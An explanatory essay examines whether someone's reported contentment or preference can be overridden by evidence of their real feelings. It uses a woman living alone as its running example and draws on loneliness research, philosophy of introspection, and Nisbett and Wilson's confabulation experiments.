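# Judging what people prefer from the gap between what they say they feel and what they feel

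## What is the gap, and what is it supposed to show?

People often judge what someone else wants by what that person seems to feel rather than what they say they feel. This habit comes up in philosophy when philosophers ask how well people know their own minds, in psychology when researchers check what people say about their emotions against other evidence, and in statistics when someone applies a survey result to a single person.

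Suppose a woman says she is content living alone. Her brother has read a newspaper report that a study found people who live alone claim to be content but are lonely. He concludes that she would rather live with somebody. The same thought appears in fiction. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022), a review of loneliness questionnaires, opens with the novelist Jodi Picoult's remark that when someone is a loner, "no matter what they tell you, it's not because they enjoy solitude".

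A *report* here means what a person says or marks on a scale about their own feeling or preference. A *feeling* is an emotional or bodily state as a person experiences it at a given time. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, taking into account everything that matters to them. "I'm content" is the woman's report, and whatever she experiences in her flat on a given evening is her feeling. Her preference is how she ranks living alone against living with somebody after weighing privacy, money, habit, company and the rest. *The gap* is any difference between what she reports feeling and what she feels.

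The brother's argument takes three steps, and they need different evidence:

- From reports to feelings: the people in the study say they are content, but they are lonely.
- From the group to her: what holds for the people in the study holds for her.
- From her feeling to her preference: she is lonely, so she would rather live with somebody.

The study he read is evidence about the link between reports and feelings only in the people who took part. Whether the result applies to his sister is a separate statistical question. For example, *Predictive factors and risk and protection groups for loneliness in older adults*, a population-based study, found that loneliness was twice as common among people living alone as in the whole population, but that 80 percent of those living alone did not feel lonely.

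People who feel lonely may still prefer to live alone. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Living Preference Modifies the Associations of Living Arrangements With Loneliness*, analysed a survey of 13,364 people in China aged 65 and over. Interviewers asked each person which living arrangement they liked best and, separately, how often they felt lonely or isolated. Of the 2,143 who lived alone, 1,081 felt lonely at least sometimes, and 772 of these (71 percent) said they preferred living alone. However, the survey combined "alone" and "only with spouse" into one answer. Nearly all of the people living alone had no spouse, most because they were widowed, and some may have chosen that answer because they wanted a husband or wife back. The brother could also object that a stated preference is just another report. He would then be claiming a second gap, between what people say they prefer and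 what they actually prefer, and his study did not look for one.

### Where an apparent gap can come from

Researchers find a gap by comparing a report with a second source, called a *comparison measure*, such as heart rate, a longer questionnaire or repeated mood ratings. When the two don't match, there are at least five possible explanations, and they support different conclusions about the woman.

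She may be insincere, knowing that she is lonely but telling her brother otherwise. Loneliness carries a stigma. *Exploring the nature and variation of the stigma associated with loneliness* looks at shame and the inclination to conceal loneliness, and measures respondents' own loneliness with four questions that avoid the word. If she is being insincere, more privacy should narrow the gap between what she says and what she feels. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* separates deliberate impression management from self-deception, and describes evidence that only impression management varied with whether answers were public or anonymous.

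How much people hold back from an interviewer is less settled. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews* describes earlier research in which respondents reported fewer depressive symptoms when an interviewer took part than when they answered anonymously online. *Mode Effects on Self-Reported Health Across Web-Based, Interviewer-Administered, and Nurse-Administered Modes* found no clear difference in mental health scores in a nationally representative British sample. But its respondents filled in the mental health questions themselves even when an interviewer or nurse was present, so the study is a fairly weak test of what people will say aloud to a relative.

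Even proof that she was insincere would not show what she prefers. She might hide her loneliness because she wants to keep living alone and expects her brother to press her to move.

Faulty memory is a different problem, because "I've been content this year" can be wrong even when "I'm content now" is right. Lay, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Misremembering Solitude*, had 319 adults in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong rate their feelings five times a day for a week and then recall how they had felt. The errors tended to match people's beliefs about themselves. People who sought solitude for its own sake were more likely to remember it as more pleasant than they had rated it at the time, while those who were alone for reasons such as rejection or social anxiety tended to remember more loneliness than they had recorded. So if the woman's memory is at fault, the remedy is to ask her how she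 feels today, and the correction might be upward or downward.

The gap can also come from how people use words and scales. When the sister says she is "content", she may be judging how her life is going or describing her mood. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national statistics offices, distinguishes the two as life evaluation and affect. It also recommends measuring positive and negative feelings separately, because a person can report both strongly over the same 24 hours. The brother's understanding of the study, "They claim to be content but are lonely", assumes that nobody is both, but his sister could well be both on the same day. Two people with the same feeling may also pick different points on a scale. If the disagreement comes from usage, she has made no mistake, and her brother needs to ask what she means.

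She could also be sincere, up to date and clear about her words, but mistaken about what she feels. This would be an introspective error, such as taking a steady low mood for tiredness. *Introspection* is whatever process people ordinarily use to judge their own current mental states from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits the term to states that are happening now or have only just passed, so misremembering last winter doesn't count. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how often introspective errors happen. If she has made one, asking her again in private will not help, and she may have ranked her options based on a false belief about how one of them feels. Of the explanations that put the fault with her, this one gives her brother the most reason to doubt her stated preference, but he still can't infer from it how she would rank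 the options if she noticed the error.

Finally, the comparison measure may be wrong and the report right. Maes and colleagues reviewed the eight most common loneliness questionnaires and judged that every one included items that do not measure loneliness. In many of the scales and subscales, this was true of about half the items. The most widely used, the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, has only two such items. One is "I am an outgoing person", so a quiet woman who likes being quiet would score as slightly lonelier for answering honestly. Who counts as lonely can also depend on which measure is used. *Single-item versus scale* notes that reviews have found over 60 loneliness scales and that researchers have not agreed on a gold standard. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that the people who count as lonely on a long questionnaire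 are not the same people who count as lonely on a single question.

In May 2019 Paul Dolan, a happiness researcher at the London School of Economics, told the Hay Festival that married people are happier than others only when their spouse is in the room as they answer, and miserable otherwise. The Independent was among the outlets that repeated the claim. Like the claim in the brother's newspaper, it holds that people say they are happy when they are not. It rested on a survey category called "married, spouse absent", which Dolan took to mean that the spouse was absent from the interview. It actually meant that the spouse was not living in the household. *No, Marriage Doesn't Make You F-ing Miserable*, in the Washington Free Beacon, explains that the economist Gray Kimbrough spotted the mistake and also pointed out that the information on marital status came from a different survey several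 months earlier. Dolan replied that "we have misinterpreted the variable", though he stood by his broader view that marriage is generally better for men than for women. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2019), in *Trouble and strife*, added that people with absent spouses were still happier than people who had divorced or never married. Dolan's figures did not compare what married people say with and without a spouse listening, so they contained no gap to explain. The Washington Free Beacon reports that the sociologist Nicholas Wolfinger tried something close to that comparison, using a survey question on whether anyone was in the room, and found extremely small differences in reported happiness.

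### What a wrong report leaves open

Even if the brother establishes that his sister's report is false, he still does not know what she feels. If she marked her contentment as 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 8 is wrong, ten other marks remain, and two of them are higher. If she said in words that she was content, the range is wider still, because she may be bored, grieving or worried about money rather than lonely. Ruling out one answer identifies the right one only when there were just two possible answers. Otherwise he needs separate evidence of what she feels or of how her reports usually err, and once he has that, knowing that her report is false adds little.

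### How the doubts add up

An argument that needs all three of its steps to be right can be weaker than any one of them. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and errors in the steps are independent, all three are right about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). For all three to be right 80 percent of the time, each would have to be right about 93 percent of the time.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. For the step from loneliness to wanting to live with somebody, 80 percent is probably too high. In the Chinese survey, only 29 percent of the lonely people living alone said they preferred to live with their children, and using that figure for this step brings the product below 20 percent. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If they tend to fail in the same cases, the chance that all three hold is higher, up to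 80 percent. It can be as low as 40 percent if they tend to fail in different cases.

The chance that she would rather live with somebody may be higher than 51 percent, because the brother's conclusion can be true even if his argument fails. For example, she might not be lonely but want a lodger for the rent. If something like that were so in a quarter of the cases where the argument fails, his conclusion would be true about 63 percent of the time. In roughly a fifth of the cases where it was true, it would be true for reasons unrelated to his argument.

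### The case for the inference

The brother has some reason for his view, since people do hide loneliness and misjudge their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) observes that few if any contemporary philosophers think people are infallible about all their mental states. In some groups, loneliness is also more likely than not. In *Six-year mortality associated with living alone and loneliness*, a study of Swedes born in 1930, 74 percent of the 75-year-old women who lived alone reported feeling lonely, against 27.5 percent of those who lived with someone. But that figure comes from what the women themselves said. It is a reason to expect loneliness in such a woman before she has said how she feels, but a much weaker reason to overrule her once she has said she is content.

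He can also appeal to the standard definition of loneliness, which Maes and colleagues take from the psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Anne Peplau. They define it as the unpleasant experience of having social relations that are deficient in some important way. A lonely person therefore lacks something, and usually wants it. The Chinese survey gives this some support, since 29 percent of the lonely people living alone preferred to live with their children, compared with 18 percent of those who were not lonely. So loneliness is evidence about the preference, but not very strong evidence, because the lonely person may want a closer friend or more visitors, and could have either while still living alone.

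Perhaps the argument is strongest when it relies on someone who knows her rather than on the study. Friends sometimes notice a change of mood before the person does. Mund and colleagues asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the loneliness of 160 people. These ratings correlated with the people's own at between .49 and .61, depending on the questionnaire (a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement), so outsiders clearly notice something.

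Outsiders also misjudge what people feel, in both directions. Mund and colleagues cite earlier studies in which parents and friends tended to underestimate loneliness. In *The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research*, a study in rural China, proxies rated 242 people as lonelier than those people rated themselves, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only .31. The OECD tells statistics offices not to let one member of a household answer for another about well-being. An outsider's confidence can even lead someone to misjudge their own feelings. The encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge gives the hypothetical example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her.

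Still, a friend who has watched this woman stop phoning people and go quiet on Sundays has evidence about her, and does not need to argue from a group. The friend has to make only two inferences, from the signs to her feeling and from her feeling to her preference. If each were right 80 percent of the time, both would be right 64 percent of the time.

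## How do people know what they feel, and can they be wrong?

A woman who says she is content could be sincere and still mistaken about what she feels. How likely that is depends partly on how people come to know their feelings. Philosophers have offered at least six accounts of this, which differ in the errors they allow and how far someone like her brother could correct them.

Most of the accounts try to explain *first-person authority*, the presumption that what people sincerely say about their own minds is true. *Partial First-Person Authority* (Andreotta, 2023) separates the idea that people know their own mental states in a way nobody else can from the idea that what they say about those states is more likely to be true than what others say. The first can be true without the second, because a private way of finding something out need not be reliable.

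### From infallibility to inference

The least popular view today is that people cannot be wrong about their own minds. A person is infallible about her mental states if she cannot falsely believe that she is in one, so a woman who believes she is content when she isn't is not infallible. A person is omniscient about her mental states if she cannot be in one without knowing it, which rules out a woman who is lonely and doesn't notice.

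People usually attribute this view to Descartes, but his own claim was more cautious. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, he wrote that people can perceive their emotions clearly if they take great care to judge no more than what they are inwardly aware of. He thought this rule very difficult to follow, at least for sensations, and a casual remark to a brother over the phone probably wouldn't meet it.

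A case that philosophers credit to Rogers Albritton suggests that people can be wrong even about whether they are in pain. During a fraternity initiation, a student sees a razor, puts on a blindfold and hears that someone is about to draw the razor across his throat. He feels something, cries out, and believes for a moment that he is in pain. Then he decides that the sensation is one of cold, and the object at his throat turns out to be an icicle. A defender of infallibility could say that the student's belief came from what he had heard, so it was not introspective and doesn't count. Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, answers by imagining a more reflective student who also judges, by introspection, that he is introspecting his pain. If the defender is right, that second judgement is both introspective and false, so the defender must still accept that introspection can err.

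Brie Gertler and others defend a narrower view, that people are directly acquainted with some of their experiences. A person might infer from wet pavement that it rained last night, but she is aware of an itch directly, without inferring it from anything else. By attending to the itch, she can think "I'm now experiencing this quality". Under the right conditions, the quality itself is part of the thought, so she could not have the thought without the itch.

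People can make mistakes about what they feel when they try to name it. William James pointed out that to know a mental state, a person has to classify it as well as experience it. *On Knowing How I Feel About That* (Herzberg, 2019) describes how this might work for sadness. A person feels something at her first serious loss and remembers it. Later she judges that a new feeling is of the same type, and eventually that it is what other people call sadness. She can be wrong in either judgment, and her memory of the original feeling may have drifted. Nobody could correct her if she said only "it feels like this", but "I'm lonely" depends on similar comparisons, so it can be wrong.

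David Armstrong compared introspection to perception, calling it a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his account, a pain and the awareness of that pain are separate states, and one normally causes the other. A scanner can malfunction, so error is always possible, and how often it happens is a question for research. Jorge Morales has proposed a version in which judgements normally become more accurate as the experience gets stronger. If he is right, the woman would be unlikely to miss grief but might well miss a faint, steady loneliness. Armstrong also accepted that a scanner could in principle detect somebody else's mental states, so feelings would be private only because of how our brains happen to be connected. Sydney Shoemaker objected that Armstrong's account would allow a rational person to be "self-blind" and take an aspirin without grasping that she was in pain, which he thought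 was impossible.

Gilbert Ryle (1949) thought that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, except that they are always present to observe their own behaviour and can overhear their own silent speech. The psychologist Daryl Bem came closest to the extreme version of this view, on which someone might know that she likes Thai food because she has noticed herself driving across town for it. Peter Carruthers (2011) proposes that a single "mindreading" system evolved for interpreting other people and that humans later turned it on themselves. The system uses sensory information, including inner speech and mental images, and what the person knows about the situation.

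In Krista Lawlor's example of this kind of self-interpretation, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" go through her mind. She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants another child or is daydreaming. She might imagine holding a newborn, notice that this makes her happy, and infer that she does want one.

Accounts based on inference support the brother most, because a good observer might interpret his sister better than she does. But she has evidence that he lacks, such as what goes through her mind on a Sunday evening, and his newspaper study contains nothing about her behaviour. Even Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments on why people choose things often serve as evidence for such accounts, held that people know their current sensations and attitudes with "near certainty".

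Andreotta takes a middle position that seems to fit emotions best. He argues that people have direct access to their sensations and beliefs but must interpret these to know what emotion they are feeling. The woman may know without interpretation that her chest is tight and that she expects nobody to ring this evening. But she has to work out whether this amounts to loneliness, much as her brother would, though he has less evidence.

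### Deciding what one wants

Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. To decide whether she believes there will be a third world war, a person thinks about world politics, just as she would to decide whether there will be one. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because the person looks through the belief to what it is about. Alex Byrne turns this method into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Nobody can reason from *p* without already believing it, so anyone who follows the rule correctly concludes that they believe *p*, even when *p* is false.

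The method can extend to wants. A person choosing an ice cream thinks about the flavours rather than her desires. The corresponding rule would be that people normally want what is good. The word "normally" allows for error, because the woman might judge that company would be good for her and still not want it.

Emotions are harder. Byrne's rule for disgust is that if something is disgusting and produces disgust reactions in you, you should believe you feel disgust at it. Andreotta objects that finding out whether mouldy bread appears disgusting already means finding out whether it disgusts you, so the rule adds nothing. Loneliness looks harder still, because the woman could study her empty flat for hours without learning whether she is lonely.

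Richard Moran (2001) thinks that transparency works because people are responsible for their attitudes. Suppose the brother asks his sister whether she would like to live with somebody. On Moran's account, she normally makes up her mind by considering the arrangement itself, including who the other person would be, how much rent it would save and what the evenings would be like, rather than by searching her mind for a desire that is already there. When she says "No, I'd rather live alone", she is stating the conclusion she has just reached. Victoria McGeer compares this kind of knowledge to that of a driver, who knows where the car is going because she is steering it, whereas a passenger may know by watching.

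An observer cannot refute a decision in the way that two better thermometers reading 21 degrees can refute a reading of 18. If the woman decides to go on living alone, a raised pulse on Sunday evenings does not show that she decided something else. Her brother can still give her reasons to decide differently, or point out that she has relied on a false belief about what sharing a flat would cost. He can also watch what she does next. On McGeer's account, someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to going when the chance comes. If the woman advertises for a flatmate the following week, her brother can fairly ask whether she has changed her mind or had never really decided.

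Moran's argument has limits. He applies it mainly to beliefs, desires and intentions, and nobody decides to be lonely. Some desires don't respond to reasons either, since a person can resolve that she doesn't want a cigarette and go on wanting one. Nishi Shah and David Velleman also point out that thinking about what one believes can produce a new belief instead of uncovering the old one. The same can happen with desires, so what the woman says today may not show what she wanted last spring. But a preference, in the sense of a ranking that takes everything into account, is much closer to a decision than to a craving, so Moran's argument does apply to the brother's last step, from her feeling to her preference.

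### Expressing a feeling

Dorit Bar-On starts from what people blurt out. Wittgenstein suggested that a hurt, crying child learns from adults to use words in place of crying. On the simplest version of this idea, "I'm in pain" is no more true or false than a wince. In Bar-On's version (2004), "I'm so happy!" is true if the speaker is happy, but it comes directly from the happiness, without evidence or judgement. She calls such statements *avowals*. On her account, it is normally odd to reply "Are you sure it's happiness?" because the speaker never drew a conclusion that someone could check.

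Andreotta argues that this view has trouble explaining how people misattribute emotions to themselves. The view also covers only reports that are avowals, such as "I'm so lonely!" said in tears. Marking contentment as 8 out of 10 after a moment's thought probably isn't an avowal, so the presumption that Bar-On explains may not extend to most survey answers.

These accounts need not conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, it is implausible that any one of them covers all self-knowledge. The woman might know an ache by acquaintance, interpret it as loneliness, and decide she would rather live alone anyway. Her brother could hardly correct her about how the ache feels, but he might be right that it is loneliness.

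### Schwitzgebel's argument about emotion

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007; published in a journal in 2008), Schwitzgebel argues that people are often and badly wrong about what they are experiencing right now, even when they are calm, attentive and sincere. He sets aside motives, character traits and memories of the distant past, which people are already known to misjudge.

Schwitzgebel begins with questions about what emotions are like. Do people always feel joy when they are joyful? Does joy have a single core, or is it sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut? Is there more to the experience of anger than feeling one's body get worked up? Most people can say at once how many wheels a car has, but they hesitate over these questions. He thinks they hesitate because the experience itself is unclear to them. Their problem is different from that of a man who knows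 exactly what shade of tangerine his Volvo is and merely lacks a name for it.

Next he asks whether his readers really enjoy Christmas, whether they really feel bad while doing the dishes, and whether they are happier weeding or at a restaurant with their families. He suspects that most people have a poor idea of what brings them pleasure or suffering.

Schwitzgebel argues that people can be badly wrong even about a particular emotion they are attending to. In his example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He denies it, then honestly tries to find out whether he is angry, and still finds no anger. "But I'm wrong, of course," he writes, because his wife "reads my face better than I introspect".

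He considers two ways to explain the mistake away. The anger may have been unconscious, so there was nothing to find, or he may have felt it clearly and given it the wrong name. He doubts that these explanations cover every mistake about an emotion, and thinks people can also misjudge what they are feeling.

He then argues that people misjudge other kinds of experience as well as emotion. Most people he asks believe they see a fairly wide area sharply at any one moment. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre of their view it must be before they can tell a jack from a queen. After trying exercises like this, most people he has spoken to conclude they had misjudged their own visual experience.

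Experts also disagree about what thinking is like. At a 2002 seminar in Santa Cruz, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking involves an experience of its own, beyond images and feelings. In a poll at the end, seventeen said it does and eight disagreed. Unless people's minds differ enormously, some of these philosophers were badly wrong about their own experience.

If people are this unreliable, their confidence may come from carelessness. Schwitzgebel suggests that they become careless because nobody ever shows them decisive evidence that they were wrong.

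### Which errors does the argument establish?

The argument is most convincing about the structure of experience. The philosophers at Santa Cruz were well placed to know what thinking is like, yet they disagreed, and they could not all have been right unless their minds worked very differently from one another. But errors about structure give the brother little reason to doubt his sister when she says she isn't lonely. She can be right about that even if she is wrong about whether loneliness is a feeling in the chest.

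Schwitzgebel relies mainly on the scene with the dishes to show that people can be wrong about whether they feel an emotion at all. The story is believable, and many readers will remember something like it, but it contains no independent check on whether he was angry. He relies on his wife's reading of his face and on the fact that he is usually wrong in such situations. Presumably he knows this partly because he has admitted it afterwards, and those admissions were also reports about his own feelings.

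Schwitzgebel concedes that his self-image and his lack of calm influenced his denial that he was angry, but he replies that such pressures are probably present whenever people judge their emotions. That seems right for a man whose wife has just said he is angry, but less so for someone filling in an anonymous questionnaire. His wife was also looking at his face when she corrected him, rather than relying on research about husbands in general.

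Errors about pleasantness would matter most for preferences, because someone who is wrong about which evenings she enjoys could easily choose a life that suits her badly. The essay has the least evidence for such errors, mostly pointed questions and a reference to other people's research. The questions are also about kinds of occasion rather than single moments. Whether someone enjoys Christmas is a generalisation over many Christmases, so she could get it wrong through bad memory even if she was right about her feelings at every moment.

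Schwitzgebel describes a plausible way for such errors to arise. People know that weeding is unpleasant work, so they may infer, without checking, that they feel bad while doing it. The same habit could mislead the woman in either direction. She might assume that, because she chose to live alone, she is content. Or, having often heard that people who live alone are lonely, she might mistake an ordinary dull evening for loneliness.

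He also grants that some experiences are hard to get wrong, such as a vivid pain or a bright red object straight ahead. Severe loneliness may also be hard to get wrong, in which case most errors would involve mild or mixed feelings.

### Replies from Hurlburt and Silins

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt is more optimistic about introspection, if people use a careful method. His volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random times. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. Within a day or so an interviewer goes through the notes with them and tries to separate what they experienced from what they assume about themselves. Volunteers only have to describe particular moments, such as ten past four on Tuesday, and never have to make general judgments, such as whether they enjoy Christmas.

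Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tried the method together on a volunteer they call Melanie and published their argument about the results in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection afterwards and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

Better interviewing may not settle the dispute. To calibrate an instrument, in this case introspection, a researcher needs an independent measurement of the same thing. Alvin Goldman points out that every other measurement of sensations ultimately depends on introspection. A brain scan can identify pain only because earlier subjects said when they were in pain.

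Maja Spener suggests looking instead for things people could not do unless introspection worked. Someone who can focus a pair of binoculars must be able to tell when things look blurry. There may be a similar test for loneliness. If the woman rings a friend when she says she is lonely, and stops looking for company afterwards, she is probably noticing something real.

Silins argues that errors in introspection do not by themselves justify scepticism about it. He is asking whether people know that they are introspecting, not whether introspection is accurate, but several of his points apply to both questions. A source that is sometimes wrong can still provide knowledge. For example, a newspaper that misspells names can still be a good source on whether there has been an earthquake. The sceptic therefore has to show that introspection is unreliable. Schwitzgebel uses "unreliable" broadly, to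 cover cases where introspection gives no answer as well as cases where it gives a wrong one.

Silins compares this with a neighbour who rarely answers questions but is nearly always right when he does. Suppose a researcher asks a volunteer to name his feeling on 100 occasions. He says "I don't know" on 60 of them and is right on 36 of the other 40. Introspection gives him a correct answer only 36 percent of the time, but when he does answer, he is right 90 percent of the time. The woman has given an answer, so the relevant figure for her is how often such answers are right when they are given.

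How well people know what they feel can also depend on the conditions. Silins argues that people who often misjudge whether they are introspecting their hunger could still know that they are when they feel starving. By the same reasoning, someone who judges mild hunger poorly could still judge extreme hunger well. If introspection is several different processes, as Schwitzgebel himself later argued, a sceptic has to test each one separately.

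Experiments designed to show that people misjudge their own feelings are hard to interpret, as one of Silins's examples shows. Brian Wansink and colleagues served some people soup from bowls that secretly refilled. These people ate 73 percent more than those with ordinary bowls but rated their hunger and fullness about the same. Silins thinks they probably judged their hunger by looking at the bowl. However, he accepts that seeing the bowl may have changed how full they felt, in which case their ratings were correct. He is also cautious about the data, because much of Wansink's other work has been heavily criticized. The same ambiguity could arise with almost any feeling, because whatever an experimenter does to change what people say about a feeling may also change the feeling.

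Silins's points are a good answer to the claim that people never know what they feel, but they don't show that people nearly always know. The brother, who isn't a general sceptic, needs evidence about reports like his sister's, in which someone calmly says that she is content. Schwitzgebel's essay has very little on reports of that kind.

### Knowing what a feeling is about

People can also be right that they feel something but mistake what the feeling is about. Herzberg treats an emotion such as fear of a snake as a feeling plus a separate representation of the snake. To know how she feels about something, a person has to identify the feeling and its object, and recognise that the feeling is about that object.

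Any of these can go wrong. People might mistake fatigue for sadness, or assume that a feeling is about something just because the two occurred together. They might also mistake the object of a feeling. For example, a listener with no musical training might think he hates the tempo of a musical style when he actually hates its metre. In an extreme case, someone might believe he is angry at his spouse no matter what he is really angry about.

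A feeling can also be about something other than its cause. News of rain may cause disappointment, but the disappointment is about the lost picnic. Herzberg complains that psychologists often confuse "How is this making you feel?" with "How do you feel about this?" Only the first question requires a causal judgement, and he sees no reason to think that people are as reliable about causes.

This kind of error may be the most important one for the brother's inference. Suppose his sister feels low every Sunday evening, alone in her flat. The feeling might be about living alone, work on Monday, or her last argument with him. If she misreads it, she could move in with somebody and find that Sunday evenings are no better. Her brother can make the same mistake if he sees her low and alone and concludes that the feeling is about being alone. He is probably more likely to make it, since she at least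 knows what she was thinking about at the time.

Herzberg doesn't conclude that people rarely know what their emotions are about. He thinks a feeling and its object can help to identify each other. Someone with a horror of spiders who sees one hanging beside her head has little trouble recognising her fear, and someone who recognises surprise knows to look for something unexpected. He also holds that a possible confusion undermines knowledge only if it is relevant. In an example he borrows from Goldman, a man who tends to mistake wolves for dogs still knows that the dachshund in front of him is a dog. Herzberg says it is an empirical question how often people confuse their emotions in ways that do matter.

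### People who find their feelings hard to identify

People differ a good deal in how well they identify their emotions. *Emotional Self-Knowledge* (Stichter and Fridland, 2025) reviews research on two such differences. One is *emotional granularity*, or how finely a person distinguishes among her emotions. People with low granularity say they feel good or bad, while people with high granularity can say whether the bad feeling is anger, nervousness, shame, guilt or fear. The other is *alexithymia*, difficulty noticing, identifying and describing one's feelings, often with a tendency to avoid thinking about them. Stichter and Fridland quote an estimate that about half of autistic people have clinically significant alexithymia, roughly ten times the rate in the general population.

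A report with low granularity can still be accurate. If the woman says "I feel bad on Sundays", she may be right, even though "bad" doesn't specify whether she is lonely, bored or anxious. Researchers usually estimate granularity from repeated ratings. If someone's scores for sadness, anger and fear always rise and fall together, researchers infer that she is not telling these emotions apart. But she may be telling them apart well and living in circumstances that tend to cause all three at once.

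Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, is a better reason for doubt. Someone with it might say "I'm fine" because she has noticed nothing in particular. But the most widely used test, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, is a questionnaire that asks people how well they understand their own feelings. It therefore relies on some of the self-knowledge that people with alexithymia are thought to lack, so it could miss those who are unaware of the problem.

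If the brother had good evidence that his sister has alexithymia, he would have a specific reason to give her report less weight, but not a reason to think she is lonely. Her "I'm content" would be less informative, so his view of how she feels would be closer to what it was before he asked her.

Stichter and Fridland report that people with high granularity drink less under stress and are less likely to retaliate when they feel wronged. Low granularity goes with depression, social anxiety and eating disorders, and alexithymia also goes with depression and several anxiety disorders. Stichter and Fridland call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence that emotional self-knowledge improves mental health. That seems too strong, because the link between more self-knowledge and better health is the same correlation as the link between less self-knowledge and worse health.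 Depression might also make it harder for people to tell their emotions apart. They also suggest that people can improve with practice, for instance by learning to notice bodily signals such as a faster heartbeat, and this could be true even if self-knowledge does not improve mental health.

They also defend a link between feelings and preferences that the brother could use. They hold that an emotion is a bodily response that includes an appraisal of how a situation affects the person's goals, values and concerns. People are not always aware of their own goals, so noticing an emotion can reveal one. If the woman noticed that she was lonely, she might learn that company matters to her more than she had thought. She might also notice how relieved she is when the last guest goes home. She would still have to decide whether having company or being alone matters more to her.

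## How well do people know why they like or choose something?

If the woman who lives alone says "I'm content because it's quiet here", she reports a feeling and explains it. She could be right about the feeling but wrong about the explanation. Schwitzgebel's argument was about errors in judging present experience, but the most famous experiments on self-knowledge are about errors in judging causes.

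*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews earlier experiments and adds several new ones. In the best known, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guess that shoppers looked along the table from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs.

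In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students could still remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box.

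People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who had watched it without the noise, but 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Psychologists and philosophers call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a false explanation of themselves, with no intent to deceive.

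### Explaining oneself by plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a judgement by giving a cause that seems sensible, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. For example, when a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then quickly checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

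People's explanations of why they like or choose something are often correct. A man who is hit by a stranger will rightly say that this is why he dislikes the stranger, but anybody else could have said the same. So Nisbett and Wilson propose comparing people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who know only the general facts. If the outsiders are just as accurate, we need not suppose that people observe the causes of their own judgements.

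Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made this comparison. They had women read a long application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the application described the candidate as attractive, whether it called her academic record superb, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the candidate on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

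| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated at .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because everybody learns what counts as a sign of intelligence, whereas few people know, for instance, that expecting to meet someone tends to make us rate her more favourably. For the other three ratings, the readers' explanations were nearly worthless and closely matched the observers' equally poor guesses.

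### Knowing that one likes something

Nisbett and Wilson do not extend this conclusion to feelings in general. They write that a person knows "what his current sensations are", and that nearly all psychologists and philosophers would say he knows his "emotions, evaluations, and plans" better than an observer does. They grant people "near certainty" only about private facts like these, not about mental processes, which people may not be able to observe at all. They hedge slightly, putting the word "knowledge" in quotation marks and partly attributing the view to other people. But they rely on this view to explain why people think they can observe their own mental processes. In their account, people know so much about what they feel that they assume they also know how they came to feel it.

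Elsewhere in the paper, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people sometimes cannot report even an evaluation or motive that they have. They cite several experiments as evidence, including one in which Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people who had already taken one series of electric shocks to take another, and gave them either a good reason or a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster during the second series and showed weaker skin responses, as if the shocks hurt them less, but they did not report significantly less pain. This would be an exception to the concession, but only if learning speed and skin responses are better evidence of how much a shock hurts than what the person says. The shocks may have hurt just as much as people reported.

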